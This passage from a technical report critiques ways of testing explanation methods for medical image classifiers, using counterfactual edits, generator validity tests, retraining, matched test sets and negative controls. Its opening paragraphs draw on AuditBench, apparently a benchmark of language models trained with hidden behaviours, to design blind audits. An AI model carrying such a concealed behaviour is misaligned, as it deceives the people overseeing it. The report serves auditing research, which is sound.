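The success rates do not carry over to medical images, because an ordinary image classifier returns only a score, whereas a language model can reveal its training data in what it writes. But an image classifier is not trained to conceal what it relies on, so once someone thinks of adding a hospital tag to an image, they can see the output change.

The design does carry over. In Adebayo and colleagues' user study, people rated whether they would recommend a model, but a blind audit should ask them to name the feature the model relies on. The test setter could train a dozen classifiers with different artefacts at different rates, including a diffuse artefact such as blur. Separate groups of auditors could receive only the outputs, the outputs and weights, or the training images as well. Comparing the groups' results would show how much each level of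 access helps.

Several of the classifiers in the test should have no shortcut, because an auditor of a hospital's model has to be able to conclude that there is none. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and ten guesses are allowed, so an investigator loses nothing by guessing. The test should instead limit the guesses, accept "none" as an answer, and count false alarms as well as successes.

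The setter should also vary how the shortcut gets into the model. *AuditBench* models were much easier to audit when they had learned from documents, so a benchmark with only those models would have overstated how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief additional training may leave clearer traces than those that develop naturally. This is a reason to train some image networks from scratch on data containing the artefact.

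Scoring the answers is harder when the model may rely on confounders that nobody planted. A medical archive has confounders of its own, so an auditor looking for a planted tag may correctly report that the model relies on rulers. *AuditBench* has the same difficulty because its models kept the quirks of the model they came from. Before marking such an answer wrong, whoever planted the tag should add a ruler to some images and measure how the model's output changes.

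## Testing a method against edits of real images and texts

Adding a ruler to a photograph and running the model again gives the ruler's true effect on the model's output for that image. An auditor can do this with any editable concept, then check whether an explanation method estimates the same effect. The test works on a finished model because it doesn't require adding anything to the training data.

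### From an edit to a reference effect

1. Take an audit image x and make a copy x′ in which one concept is different.
2. Run the model on both versions and calculate f(x′) − f(x).
3. Repeat this for many images and average the differences. The average is the reference effect.
4. Get the explanation method's estimate for the same change in the same images, and compare.

Averaging effects across images can hide a method's errors. Suppose that adding a ruler raises the score by 0.6 for pale lesions and by 0 for dark ones, and that half of the lesions are pale. A method that reports 0.3 for every image matches the average effect but is off by 0.3 on each image. If a method gives an estimate per image, it is better to compare each estimate with the measured effect for that image and then average the absolute errors.

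To be compared directly, a method's scores and the measured effects of the edits also have to be in the same units. TCAV scores are not changes in output, so an auditor can only check whether they rank the concepts in the right order.

### What makes an edit valid

The edit has to meet three conditions:

| Condition | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The intended concept changes | People or a separate concept predictor label the edited image | A predictor may itself rely on a shortcut |
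| Everything the concept does not cause stays the same | Label all the other concepts too, request an edit that changes nothing, and undo the edit | Concepts that nobody listed |
| The image stays realistic | Experts try to pick the edited image out of a set with real ones | Flaws that affect the model but that people cannot see |

Looking at the picture is usually enough to check an edit to a ruler or an ink mark, but an image generator can make changes that are harder to notice. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tests for generators, based on properties that hold in every causal model. F(x, c, c′) is the generator's output for an image x with concept values c when the auditor requests the values c′.

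- Composition: requesting no change should return the same image. The error is the distance between x and F(x, c, c).
- Effectiveness: the new image should have the requested values. The error is the distance between c′ and the values that a concept predictor reads from F(x, c, c′).
- Reversibility: undoing the edit should restore the original. The error is the distance between x and F(F(x, c, c′), c′, c).

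*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies the same tests to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out one of the three tests, composition, because it is ill-defined for a sampling technique that strengthens the requested features.

A good result on one or two tests means little. A generator that always returns the original image is useless, but it scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. Monteiro and colleagues included such a generator when they tried the tests on coloured handwritten digits. These are some of their results for edits that should change the digit and keep the colour. The errors in the composition and reversibility columns are pixel differences, and the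 colour error is a percentage of the colour scale:

| Generator | Composition | Correct digit | Colour error | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0 | 10.5% | 1.4 | 0 |
| VAE that ignores the original image | 19.0 | 97.1% | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| VAE, colour unrelated to digit in training | 6.0 | 98.7% | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| VAE, colour follows digit | 9.2 | 97.1% | 10.7 | 11.4 |
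| VAE, colour follows digit in 99% of images | 6.7 | 96.6% | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| The same, with resampled training images | 6.7 | 99.1% | 2.3 | 8.4 |

The colour error matters most for an audit. When colour followed the digit in training, the generator still produced the right digit 97% of the time, but also changed the colour. An auditor who checked only the digit would have attributed the effect of both changes to the digit.

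The last two rows suggest resampling the training images to make digit and colour independent. This is possible if 1% of the images have a random colour, and it removes most of the problem. To use the same remedy, a hospital archive would need at least some light lesions with rulers and some dark ones without.

Confounding can also affect the concept predictor used for checking. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their predictors on the images with 1% exceptions, digit accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, and resampling raised it to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators barely changed, so a mediocre predictor may be good enough to choose between generators but not to certify one. None of these experiments used medical images.

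A generator can pass all three tests and still give a wrong reference effect. For example, it might darken the lesion by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 whenever it adds a ruler, and lighten it by 0.2 whenever it removes one. It could still return the same image when nobody requests a change, add rulers reliably, and make perfectly reversible edits. If the model's score equals the lesion's darkness, the ruler will appear to have an effect of 0.2 when the true effect is 0. Measuring darkness before and after the edit would expose the error, but only if someone thought to check it.

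*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter composition test that compares making several edits in sequence with making them all at once. This test would not catch the darkening either, because the lesion ends up equally dark both ways.

With almost no extra work, the auditor can also run the audited model on the image that the generator returned when asked to change nothing. If the score moves by 0.1 even though no concept has changed, traces left by the generator are affecting the model. Comparing two generated versions with each other, rather than one with the original, removes the part of this error that both versions share.

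### An audit of five dermatology classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) compared generated versions in this way to audit how five classifiers distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are consumer smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of a classifier that has European approval. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller imitation of the classifier that won a 2020 competition.

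The study used 20,260 dermoscopic images and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each collection, ten in all. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. A generator receives an image and a target score. It is trained to produce a new image that the classifier gives that score, that a second network cannot distinguish from real images, and that the generator can turn back into roughly the original. The generators produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image.

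The researchers kept a pair only if the classifier put its two versions on opposite sides of the threshold, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts. A photograph stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical photographs. The researchers added 100 dermoscopic images, for a total of 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Using the same photographs makes the classifiers comparable, but the findings apply only to photographs that all the generators handled well.

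Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was the malignant one or which classifier a pair belonged to. They judged which version looked more like a melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. For the first 100 pairs they used their own words, which the team then grouped into a list. For the remaining pairs they could choose from the list or add new terms. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

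These are some of the attributes they found:

| Attribute | Direction | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Hair, dermoscopic images | Usually benign | No established sign |
| More prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established sign |
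| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | No, probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin, clinical photographs | Malignant | No established sign |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. The most worrying difference was darker surrounding skin, which was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting, because the generators may mix the two. They consider both a concern, since many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin well.

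The dermatologists, like the panel that studied the StylEx images, could report attributes that were not on any list, but they could not report a pattern that affects a network's output and means nothing to people.

### What the frequencies measure

The study reports how often the dermatologists noticed each attribute, not how much the attribute affected the score. DeGrave and colleagues explain that this frequency also depends on how many photographs the attribute is relevant to, which changes the generator tends to make, and how easily a dermatologist can see them. An attribute with a large effect could therefore rank low if the change is faint.

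The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs on dermoscopic images. But when the researchers measured the effect of colour directly, the output changed most for DeepDerm, dropping by 0.17.

For this measurement, they shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and ran the classifiers again. The scores changed in the same directions as in the earlier findings. For example, pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma. This is good independent evidence for the effect of colour, similar to what Janizek and colleagues got for surgical ink by adding purple dots. Nobody could edit the other attributes cleanly, so they had no such test. They are well-supported hypotheses about what changes each classifier's scores, but there is no reference effect to compare them with.

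DeGrave and colleagues also ran a negative control on the generators. They trained a classifier on images without a red dot, then added one to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original version of their technique altered the dot, although the classifier was unlikely to be using it. The revised version left the dot unchanged.

They conclude that every attribute that differs between the two versions matters to the classifier. One small dot is weak evidence for such a general claim. The training still rewards realism, so if dark lesions usually come with redder skin, a generator may redden the skin just because the result looks more natural.

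### Explaining one opaque model with another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generators at all, because someone who sees a changed image cannot tell whether the change reflects the classifier, the generator's model of a normal image, or a side effect of training.

A study of retinal photographs supports this objection, although its main result looks like a success. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy. They asked six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to pick the generated image out of three. The participants were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), while guessing would give 33%. The ophthalmologists spotted images from an older method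 90.4% of the time.

In another test, five ophthalmologists graded images for the disease and were correct about 81% of the time on real images and 78% on generated ones. The test used only 20 images of each kind, so it could easily miss a moderate difference in accuracy. The researchers had also picked generated images that most participants had already mistaken for real ones.

When the ordinary classifier alone guided the diffusion model towards disease, the new lesions were hardly noticeable. To get convincing lesions, the researchers had to add guidance from a second classifier, which was trained to resist tiny manipulations of its input and had lower balanced accuracy (74% instead of 81%). Guidance from the ordinary classifier alone was enough to remove lesions, which suggests that the diffusion model itself was largely responsible for removing them.

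An auditor who looked at these images might conclude that the ordinary classifier relies on small haemorrhages, even though another network added them. Realism is the right goal for patient education and medical training, which Ilanchezian and colleagues mainly have in mind. For an audit, realism rules out only one kind of error, because a perfectly realistic picture can still differ from the original in several ways when the auditor wanted to change only one thing.

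Kelly and colleagues avoid the generator. Their method works on images that the classifier considers healthy:

1. For each training image that the classifier labels as diseased, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep this label when everything else is hidden. A stricter version also requires that removing these pixels changes the label.
2. For the healthy image, find the most similar diseased image and list the pixel values in its set.
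3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image and move the values inside it step by step towards the listed ones.
4. Stop when the classifier's answer changes. If it doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images, and compared it with a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. When only small changes counted as a success, the stricter version did best, with success rates of 85% on the brain scans and 67% on the skin images. When larger changes were allowed, the generators changed the answer for more of the skin images, but often by replacing much of the picture. The GAN's outputs also resembled one another far more than the originals did. This supports the objection, because outputs that look much the same for every patient provide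 little information about any individual patient.

The comparison favours a method that looks for the smallest change. The alternative copies pixel values without their arrangement, so a successful edit may mean only that brighter pixels in that spot would change the classifier's answer, not that a tumour would. Hiding pixels also produces unnatural images. Its main weakness is that the edit does not correspond to a named concept, so it can reveal that a classifier is fragile but cannot supply a reference effect for a concept such as "irregular border". Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

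The measurement still has value, although the objection is right about what people may infer from a generated image. The classifier scores the two images differently, however someone produced them, but it is uncertain which of the changes caused the difference. An auditor can investigate this by pasting parts of the original back one at a time and running the classifier after each step.

### Hiding parts of chest X-rays

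An auditor can also edit an image by covering part of it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this to test heatmaps that show how much attention a medical vision-language model gives to each part of an image while answering a question about it.

Their audit had three tests. The first measured how much of the attention fell into boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings on 637 X-rays. The second measured how much of each heatmap lay inside radiologists' more exact outlines on 643 X-rays. The third divided each image into 256 patches, covered them one at a time with grey, and recorded how far the model's score for its answer dropped. A faithful heatmap should be brightest where covering a patch lowers that score most.

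No vision-language model passed. The base version of MedGemma put less attention on the radiologists' boxes than on boxes in the wrong place. The correlation between attention and the effect of covering a patch was −0.10 for this version, −0.05 and −0.17 for two fine-tuned versions, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL. The correlation for LLaVA-RAD was 0.14, but this model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any effect for its attention to correlate with.

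When every model fails, the test may be at fault. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore included two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet and ResNet, as positive controls (models that should pass). They report that both passed all three tests, but give no figures for either classifier on the boxes or the grey patches. They give figures for both on the outlines, and for DenseNet alone on an additional test that restores the image in order of importance.

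The groups also differ less clearly in the published figures than the conclusion implies. DenseNet's heatmaps had 20.9% of their mass inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best vision-language model. In the additional test, DenseNet's heatmaps beat a random order by 0.024, and those of every vision-language model were within 0.024 of random. The negative correlations are still a good reason not to trust these heatmaps, but the positive controls do not yet show that a faithful heatmap would pass the grey-patch test.

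The results also varied between datasets, so one dataset is not enough for such an audit. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for the MedGemma models were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, has no attention map to test, so the researchers covered either the radiologist's box or a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a clearly larger effect on the second dataset but not on the first.

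Covering a patch of an image shows where the model gets its information, but not which concept it uses there. A grey square over the heart hides its size, its outline and any pacemaker wire in front of it all at once. Grey squares are also unrealistic, although the researchers found no positive correlation with any other filling they tried.

### Edits inside the model

If a concept is too hard to edit in the image, an auditor can change numbers inside the network instead. Singla and colleagues, for example, swapped the values of hidden units between two X-rays. A concept bottleneck makes this easier because each of its numbers stands for a named concept.

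Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, add a bottleneck to an existing classifier. They translate its activations into the format of BioMedCLIP, a network that matches medical images with text, and estimate a value for each concept, using 34 concepts for ovarian ultrasound and 10 for chest X-rays. A new final layer predicts the diagnosis from these values alone. When the prediction is wrong, a search sets the most influential concepts to 0 or 1 until it finds a small set of changes that corrects the prediction. They use these changes to separate causal concepts from spurious ones.

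The edits change the prediction, but only through the new final layer. That layer is linear, so an edit changes its raw output by the concept's weight multiplied by the change in the concept's value, which anyone could calculate from the weights without an experiment. The result does not show that the value for "solid component" responds to solid components in the image, or that the original classifier ever used them. If the value depends on text printed on the scan instead, setting it to 0 will correct some predictions and the auditor will blame the wrong feature.

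The two models also make different predictions. On one ultrasound test set, the original was 89% accurate and the version with the bottleneck was 85% accurate, so they must disagree on at least 4% of the images.

Thapa and colleagues then used the successful edits to retrain the final layer. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3% on a harder ultrasound set and from 57% to 59% on chest X-rays, and stayed at 85% on the easier ultrasound set. These gains are small, and a correction can improve accuracy without being causal. Erasing the printed text from some scans would be a more direct test, because it would show whether the concept value and the original classifier's output both change.

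### Texts that people can rewrite

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that scores explanation methods against reference effects on real texts. It relies on edits that most people can make, such as rewriting a restaurant review so that the food is bad and everything else stays the same. Nobody can make a comparable edit to an image of a mole, changing only its asymmetry.

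The dataset began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Paid workers rewrote each review to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or not mentioned. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for all four aspects and rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value. Two versions of a review count as a pair only if their labels differ in a single aspect, so the labels serve as a check on the first two conditions for a valid edit.

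The researchers trained language models to predict the star rating and measured how the predictions changed within each pair. These are the average changes, in stars, for a model called BERT when an aspect went from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Change in the model's prediction | Change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
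| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A faithful method's estimates should match the model's column, so an estimate of 0.98 for service would be wrong even though it is correct for people.

Abraham and colleagues tested six methods, including TCAV and the raw difference between reviews with and without a concept. For each pair, they compared the direction and size of a method's estimate with those of the measured change, both separately and together.

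A simple baseline did best overall. To estimate the effect of making the food bad, it finds another real review with bad food and the same labels for the other three aspects, then takes the difference between the model's predictions for the two reviews. Only two of the six methods matched the best result on any measure. One was a regression on all the concept labels. The other was INLP, which removes a concept's information from the activations, and it tied only on direction.

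Part of the baseline's advantage comes from the predicted labels it receives for all four aspects. The regression also receives them, but TCAV receives none at this stage. But an auditor with a concept-labelled dataset has this information too, so a complicated method that cannot beat the baseline is hard to justify. The benchmark tests only sentiment models that are small by today's standards, so the ranking may be different for a large model or a medical one.

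Like generated images, written edits can change attributes that nobody labelled. A worker who turns a friendly waiter into a rude one may also make the tone angrier. Unlike with images, anyone can notice this change by reading the two texts.

The baseline doesn't need edited examples, so an auditor could also use it on photographs. This would mean adjusting for the listed concepts, as in the ruler example, and would depend just as much on the list being complete. Four aspects cover much of what determines a restaurant's rating, but two photographs that match on four concepts can still differ in camera, lighting, body site and skin.

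## Testing a method on real data without edits

Nobody can edit a brain scan to change the patient's sex, because sex affects skull size, the proportions of many brain regions and probably other features that no one has listed. Auditors can't edit a scan to reflect a different income or hospital either. But they can choose which real patients to train or test the model on, and see how its predictions depend on that choice.

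Rane and colleagues tested ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among concepts, in two audits of models that read brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. In both audits, they gave ICON and linear probes the same list of 30 concepts plus the outcome, and ran further tests to see which method's results to trust.

### Retraining without the correlation

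The first model classifies people as either binge drinking at least weekly or never binge drinking. Its accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the variation in the model's output to sex, more than to any other concept, and almost nothing to binge drinking after accounting for sex. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too.

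To check this, Rane and colleagues trained the same kind of network on people among whom sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%.

The audited model's accuracy makes the result more convincing. In the original sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If men binge more often, and the two sexes and the two drinking groups are each about equal in size, then about 61.5% of the men and 38.5% of the women are binge drinkers. A model that calls every man a binge drinker and every woman a non-drinker would then be right about 61.5% of the time. The audited model was slightly less accurate, at 60.0%. A second network with a different architecture reached 61.2%, and ICON again attributed its output mainly to sex.

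A smaller training set does not explain this fall, because Rane and colleagues drew two samples of about 6,000 people each, with the same age distribution, and trained both networks with the same settings. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding some people's data, and the smaller training set could produce the same fall. An auditor who has to discard data should therefore train a comparison model on a random sample of the reduced size, with the original correlation left in.

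The size of the 6.7-point fall is uncertain. Each accuracy comes from about 1,200 people, so chance alone could move each one by almost 3 percentage points either way. The published margin of 0.5 points covers only the differences between five training runs. The true fall could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points, and the 53.3% accuracy could reflect a weak sign of drinking in the brain, another confounder, or very little.

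The bigger problem is that retraining produces a new model, as it did in the remove-and-retrain check on the bird photographs. Suppose a skin classifier relies on rulers, but the lesions themselves contain enough information for a diagnosis. If it is retrained on data where rulers are equally common in both classes, it may learn to use the lesions instead and keep its accuracy. The auditor would see no fall and wrongly clear the original model. The auditor could also make the opposite error, because balancing for sex weakens the link between drinking and everything that accompanies sex, such as head size. If accuracy falls, the auditor can't tell which of these the model was using.

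Rane and colleagues tested each network on held-out people from its own sample. A more direct test would have been to run the original network on the balanced test set as well, leaving out anyone it had trained on. A network that relies only on sex would drop to about 50% accuracy there without any retraining. Another option is to check whether the original network can tell drinkers from non-drinkers among men alone and among women alone.

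The retraining also doesn't show whether ICON is better than the probe, since both ranked sex highly. It mainly supports ICON's finding that the model had learned little about drinking itself. Nobody tested whether the model uses body mass index or past addiction.

### Comparing shifted and matched test sets

The second model predicts a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the gap between predicted and actual age captures accelerated ageing of the brain. The gap would be less trustworthy as a measure of this if the predictions depended on scanner settings or income.

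ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the predictions to age and under 1% to all the other concepts it picked out. The probe ranked employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure highest after age. All of these could simply be correlated with age (retired people, for instance, are older).

Rane and colleagues took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in all because two were on both lists. For each concept they tried to draw two test sets from 16,661 people whom the model had not trained on:

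1. Sort the people into two-year age groups and draw the same number from each group for both sets.
2. In the shifted set, balance the concept within every age group, so that it no longer correlates with age.
3. In the matched set, leave the correlation as it is.
4. Subtract the model's average error on the matched set from its error on the shifted set.

If the model uses income as a stand-in for age, it should do worse on the shifted set, where income no longer predicts age. This test has an advantage over retraining because it examines the finished model.

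Balancing was impossible for two of the eight concepts. Employment status could not be balanced within the youngest age groups because they contained no retired people, and scan date had a similar problem. These were the probe's top concept and ICON's top concept, so the test could not evaluate the two concepts that mattered most.

For the other six, no difference was significant. The test can rule out heavy reliance on sex or income, but it would probably miss a model that used either one as a modest extra clue. Suppose a model as accurate as this one makes the best possible use of a concept whose correlation with age is 0.3, roughly the figure for sex and income. If all the variables follow normal distributions, removing the correlation raises the error by only about 0.08 years, or one month. Even if each test set had contained half of the available people, a difference would have needed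 to exceed roughly 0.09 years to be significant.

The test can also give a false positive. Balancing blood pressure within each age group means including more young people with high blood pressure, who may have other illnesses that make their age harder to predict from a brain image. The model's error could then rise even if it uses nothing related to blood pressure.

### Testing for conditional independence

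The other check on the brain-age model is whether its prediction is independent of alcohol use conditional on age. If it is, two groups of 55-year-olds who drink different amounts should not differ in predicted age.

Rane and colleagues also held the other seven concepts fixed. With ŷ for the prediction, c for the concept, and Z for age and the other seven, they tested

ŷ ⊥ c | Z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". They trained one set of random forests (models that combine many decision trees) to predict ŷ from Z and another to predict c from Z, then checked whether the two sets of errors were correlated. If people who drink more than Z would suggest are also predicted to be older than Z would suggest, the prediction carries some information about drinking that age and the other concepts do not.

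These are the results of both checks. In the last column, a P value below 0.00625 counts as significant, because the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by the number of tests, eight.

| Concept | ICON rank after age | Probe rank after age | Change in error on shifted set (years) | P value, independence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 1 | – | impossible | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
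| Alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | – | 1 | impossible | 0.15 |

The three significant concepts are the three that ICON ranked highest, while the three that only the probe ranked highly are not significant. Rane and colleagues take this as support for ICON. It is some support, but the match is weaker than it looks. Blood pressure, which both methods ranked fifth, missed the significance threshold by only 0.00025. Each P value is also the largest from five training runs, which makes non-significant results more likely.

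The independence test also overlaps with ICON. ICON's score for a concept is roughly the variance in the prediction that the concept explains beyond age. The test checks for almost the same relationship, using a more flexible statistical method, in 3,738 of the same 5,000 people. Agreement between them suggests that ICON's ranking doesn't depend on its assumption of linear relationships. Both would be wrong in the same way if an unlisted variable were responsible for the relationship between a concept and the prediction.

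A significant result may not mean that the model relies on a shortcut. If heavy drinking ages the brain, a good brain-age model should predict older ages for heavy drinkers. The test would then flag alcohol even though the model was responding to brain shrinkage. The scan date could matter because a scanner setting changed, or because the people scanned later were less healthy for their age.

The test can miss real dependence, too. When two concepts are correlated more strongly than scan date and table position (about 0.5), holding one fixed leaves little variation in the other to test. The test also detects only correlated errors. If a model overestimated the ages of young men and underestimated those of old men by the same amount, the errors would cancel out and the test would miss the model's dependence on sex.

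### Why the two checks can disagree

Reaction time and alcohol use passed the shifted-set test but failed the independence test. Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things.

Suppose the model adds half a year to every man's predicted age and subtracts half a year from every woman's, and that its other errors are symmetrical and the same for both sexes. A man and a woman with otherwise identical scans would get predictions a year apart, so sex affects the prediction. But the average size of the error is the same for men and women at every age, so changing the proportion of men in each age group doesn't change it, and the difference between the shifted and matched sets is exactly 0. The independence test would easily detect the effect with enough people.

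The shifted-set test measures whether the model's accuracy depends on the correlation between a concept and age, which is what an auditor needs to know if they're worried about accuracy at another hospital. An auditor concerned with the causal concept effect also needs to find effects that never improved accuracy, and only the independence test has a chance of detecting those.

Conversely, the independence test may detect no dependence even though accuracy falls on the shifted set. This can happen if the concept is recorded badly or if other listed concepts carry almost the same information.

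In both tests, a non-significant result does not rule out effects too small to detect. Publishing a range for the effect is therefore more useful than reporting only whether it was significant. From "the error changes by between −0.05 and 0.10 years", a hospital can see how much accuracy it could lose, whereas "not significant" could describe a precise estimate near zero or a sample that was far too small.

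### Negative controls on real data

The dummy mark that Goyal and colleagues added to handwritten digits was a random negative control. A harder control has the same correlations as the concept being tested.

An auditor can make a control label for the brain-age model by giving each person the employment status of another randomly chosen person of the same age. The shuffled label correlates with age just as the real one does, but it contains no further information about the person's brain. If the probe scores the shuffled label about as highly as the real one, it ranked employment status first because of the correlation with age. This test takes a few minutes and needs no new scans.

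A method that has age on its list should pass easily, so a pass is evidence only that the method can handle correlations that arise through age. Shuffling within groups of the same age and income would make the test harder, but no shuffle can reproduce a correlation with an unrecorded variable.

Some concepts that seem irrelevant make bad negative controls because the image can reveal them. Scan date is one example, since equipment changes over time and a model can often detect those changes. If a method reports a concept chosen as a negative control, the auditor should check whether the image could reveal it before calling the result a false alarm.

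### The placebo concept in CCW-Net

Rountree and colleagues used a negative control on CCW-Net, a network that builds its output from concept vectors. They added a placebo concept to the network's concept list and measured how much of the effect on the output passed through the placebo's vector, where the correct answer was 0%.

In the flight task, the placebo carried 36.2% of the effect, more than the 20% it would have carried if the effect were spread evenly across the network's five concept vectors in this test. In the driving task, it carried 34.6%. With a smaller encoder in the flight task, the placebo carried 28.2% when the network was trained with the conditions on its concepts (necessity, sufficiency, independence and the optional fourth), and 98.2% without them.

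To get these percentages, the researchers compare similar inputs that differ in one real concept, such as climbing instead of diving. They swap the concept vectors one at a time and measure how much the output changes. The 98.2% therefore means that a vector with a meaningless name accounted for nearly all of the difference in output. It doesn't mean that the network based its flying on something irrelevant in the input. The vector had room for useful information about the flight, and ordinary training didn't prevent the network from storing it there.

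This result is serious for anyone who trusts a bottleneck because of its labels. The network flew as well as before and recognised the real concepts with almost the same accuracy (95.7% and 99.4% for the two pairs of concepts), so an auditor who checked only flight performance and concept accuracy would not have noticed the problem. A placebo that carries 28% is still a failure, even though the special conditions helped a lot.

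The test adds little work for anyone already training such a network. It applies less directly to a finished classifier, because adding a concept to the list requires retraining the encoder.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

A network may encode a patient's age without using it. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) proposes testing whether the network uses age by varying how strongly it encodes age and measuring the effect on fairness, meaning how evenly the network performs across groups of patients.

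The auditor trains a family of networks with several outputs that encode age to different degrees. If the unfairness comes from relying on age, it should change systematically as the encoding gets stronger or weaker. If the encoding is incidental, the unfairness should not change in the same way. Suppose a network's rate of missed diagnoses is 10 percentage points higher for older patients than for younger ones. If the gap shrinks steadily to 2 points as the networks encode less age, the original probably used age. If it stays near 10 points, the cause is more likely to be elsewhere, perhaps in poorer images or less typical disease. Plotting each network's accuracy would also show whether a smaller gap came from better results for older patients or worse results for everyone.

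The auditor first has to confirm that the encoding changed, because a flat line on the plot is uninformative if the networks all encode age about equally. In simulations where the attribute and the diagnosis had similar signal-to-noise ratios, networks that differed only in their random starting point could encode the attribute to very different degrees.

The opposite mistake is to remove diagnostic information along with the attribute. Training a network to discard information about age could also make it lose information about changes in the bones or heart that are relevant to the disease. Fairness would then change because the network lost medical information. Like balanced retraining, the test uses new networks, which the paper does not necessarily propose as replacements for the original.

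The paper also uses "shortcut" more broadly than this report does, to include attributes with a plausible biological link to the disease. A positive result therefore shows that fairness depends on the attribute, but not whether it should on medical grounds. The encoding could still be harmful after a negative result, because someone could misuse a model that reveals a patient's sex or age.

Shortcut testing could also provide a graded check on concept explanations. If reliance on age rises across a family of networks, a good method's score for age should rise too, as it should when an experimenter plants an artefact at increasing rates. But fairness is an imperfect measure of this reliance, because a model can use age in a way that changes many predictions but leaves the error rates of both groups equal.

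### Predicting failures at a new hospital

A correct explanation of a model should help predict where the model will fail. To test an explanation, the auditor writes down a prediction based on it before seeing any results from a new hospital, then compares the prediction with those results.

The binge-drinking model shows how specific such a prediction can be. One explanation is that it relies on sex alone. A rival explanation is that it has found a real sign of drinking that works equally well in men and women. In the original sample the two can hardly be told apart, but elsewhere they predict different accuracies:

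| Correlation between being male and binge drinking | Relies on sex alone | Has found a real sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23, as in the original sample | 61.5% | about 60% |
| 0 | 50% | about 60% |
| −0.23, women binge more often | 38.5% | about 60% |

The last row is the best test. Many things can reduce a model's accuracy to 50%, including a different scanner or an older population, so a fall to chance would support the first explanation only weakly. An accuracy well below chance is much harder to explain without reference to sex or something closely tied to it.

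The pattern of errors is more informative than the overall accuracy. A model that relies on sex alone should classify almost every man as a binge drinker, whichever hospital he comes from. If accuracy falls as predicted but the errors are spread evenly over both sexes, the prediction came true for the wrong reason. Accuracy can also stay high for the wrong reason if the new hospital has the same confounding as the old one, as another hospital in the same network might.

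To compare explanation methods, the auditor should record each method's prediction before testing and choose hospitals where the predictions differ. Each new hospital counts as one test, however many patients it has, because anything unusual about the hospital affects all of them.

### Agreement with clinicians

All these checks take time and data. Asking a radiologist whether an explanation makes sense is much easier, but the answer is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful, as a 2026 chest X-ray model shows.

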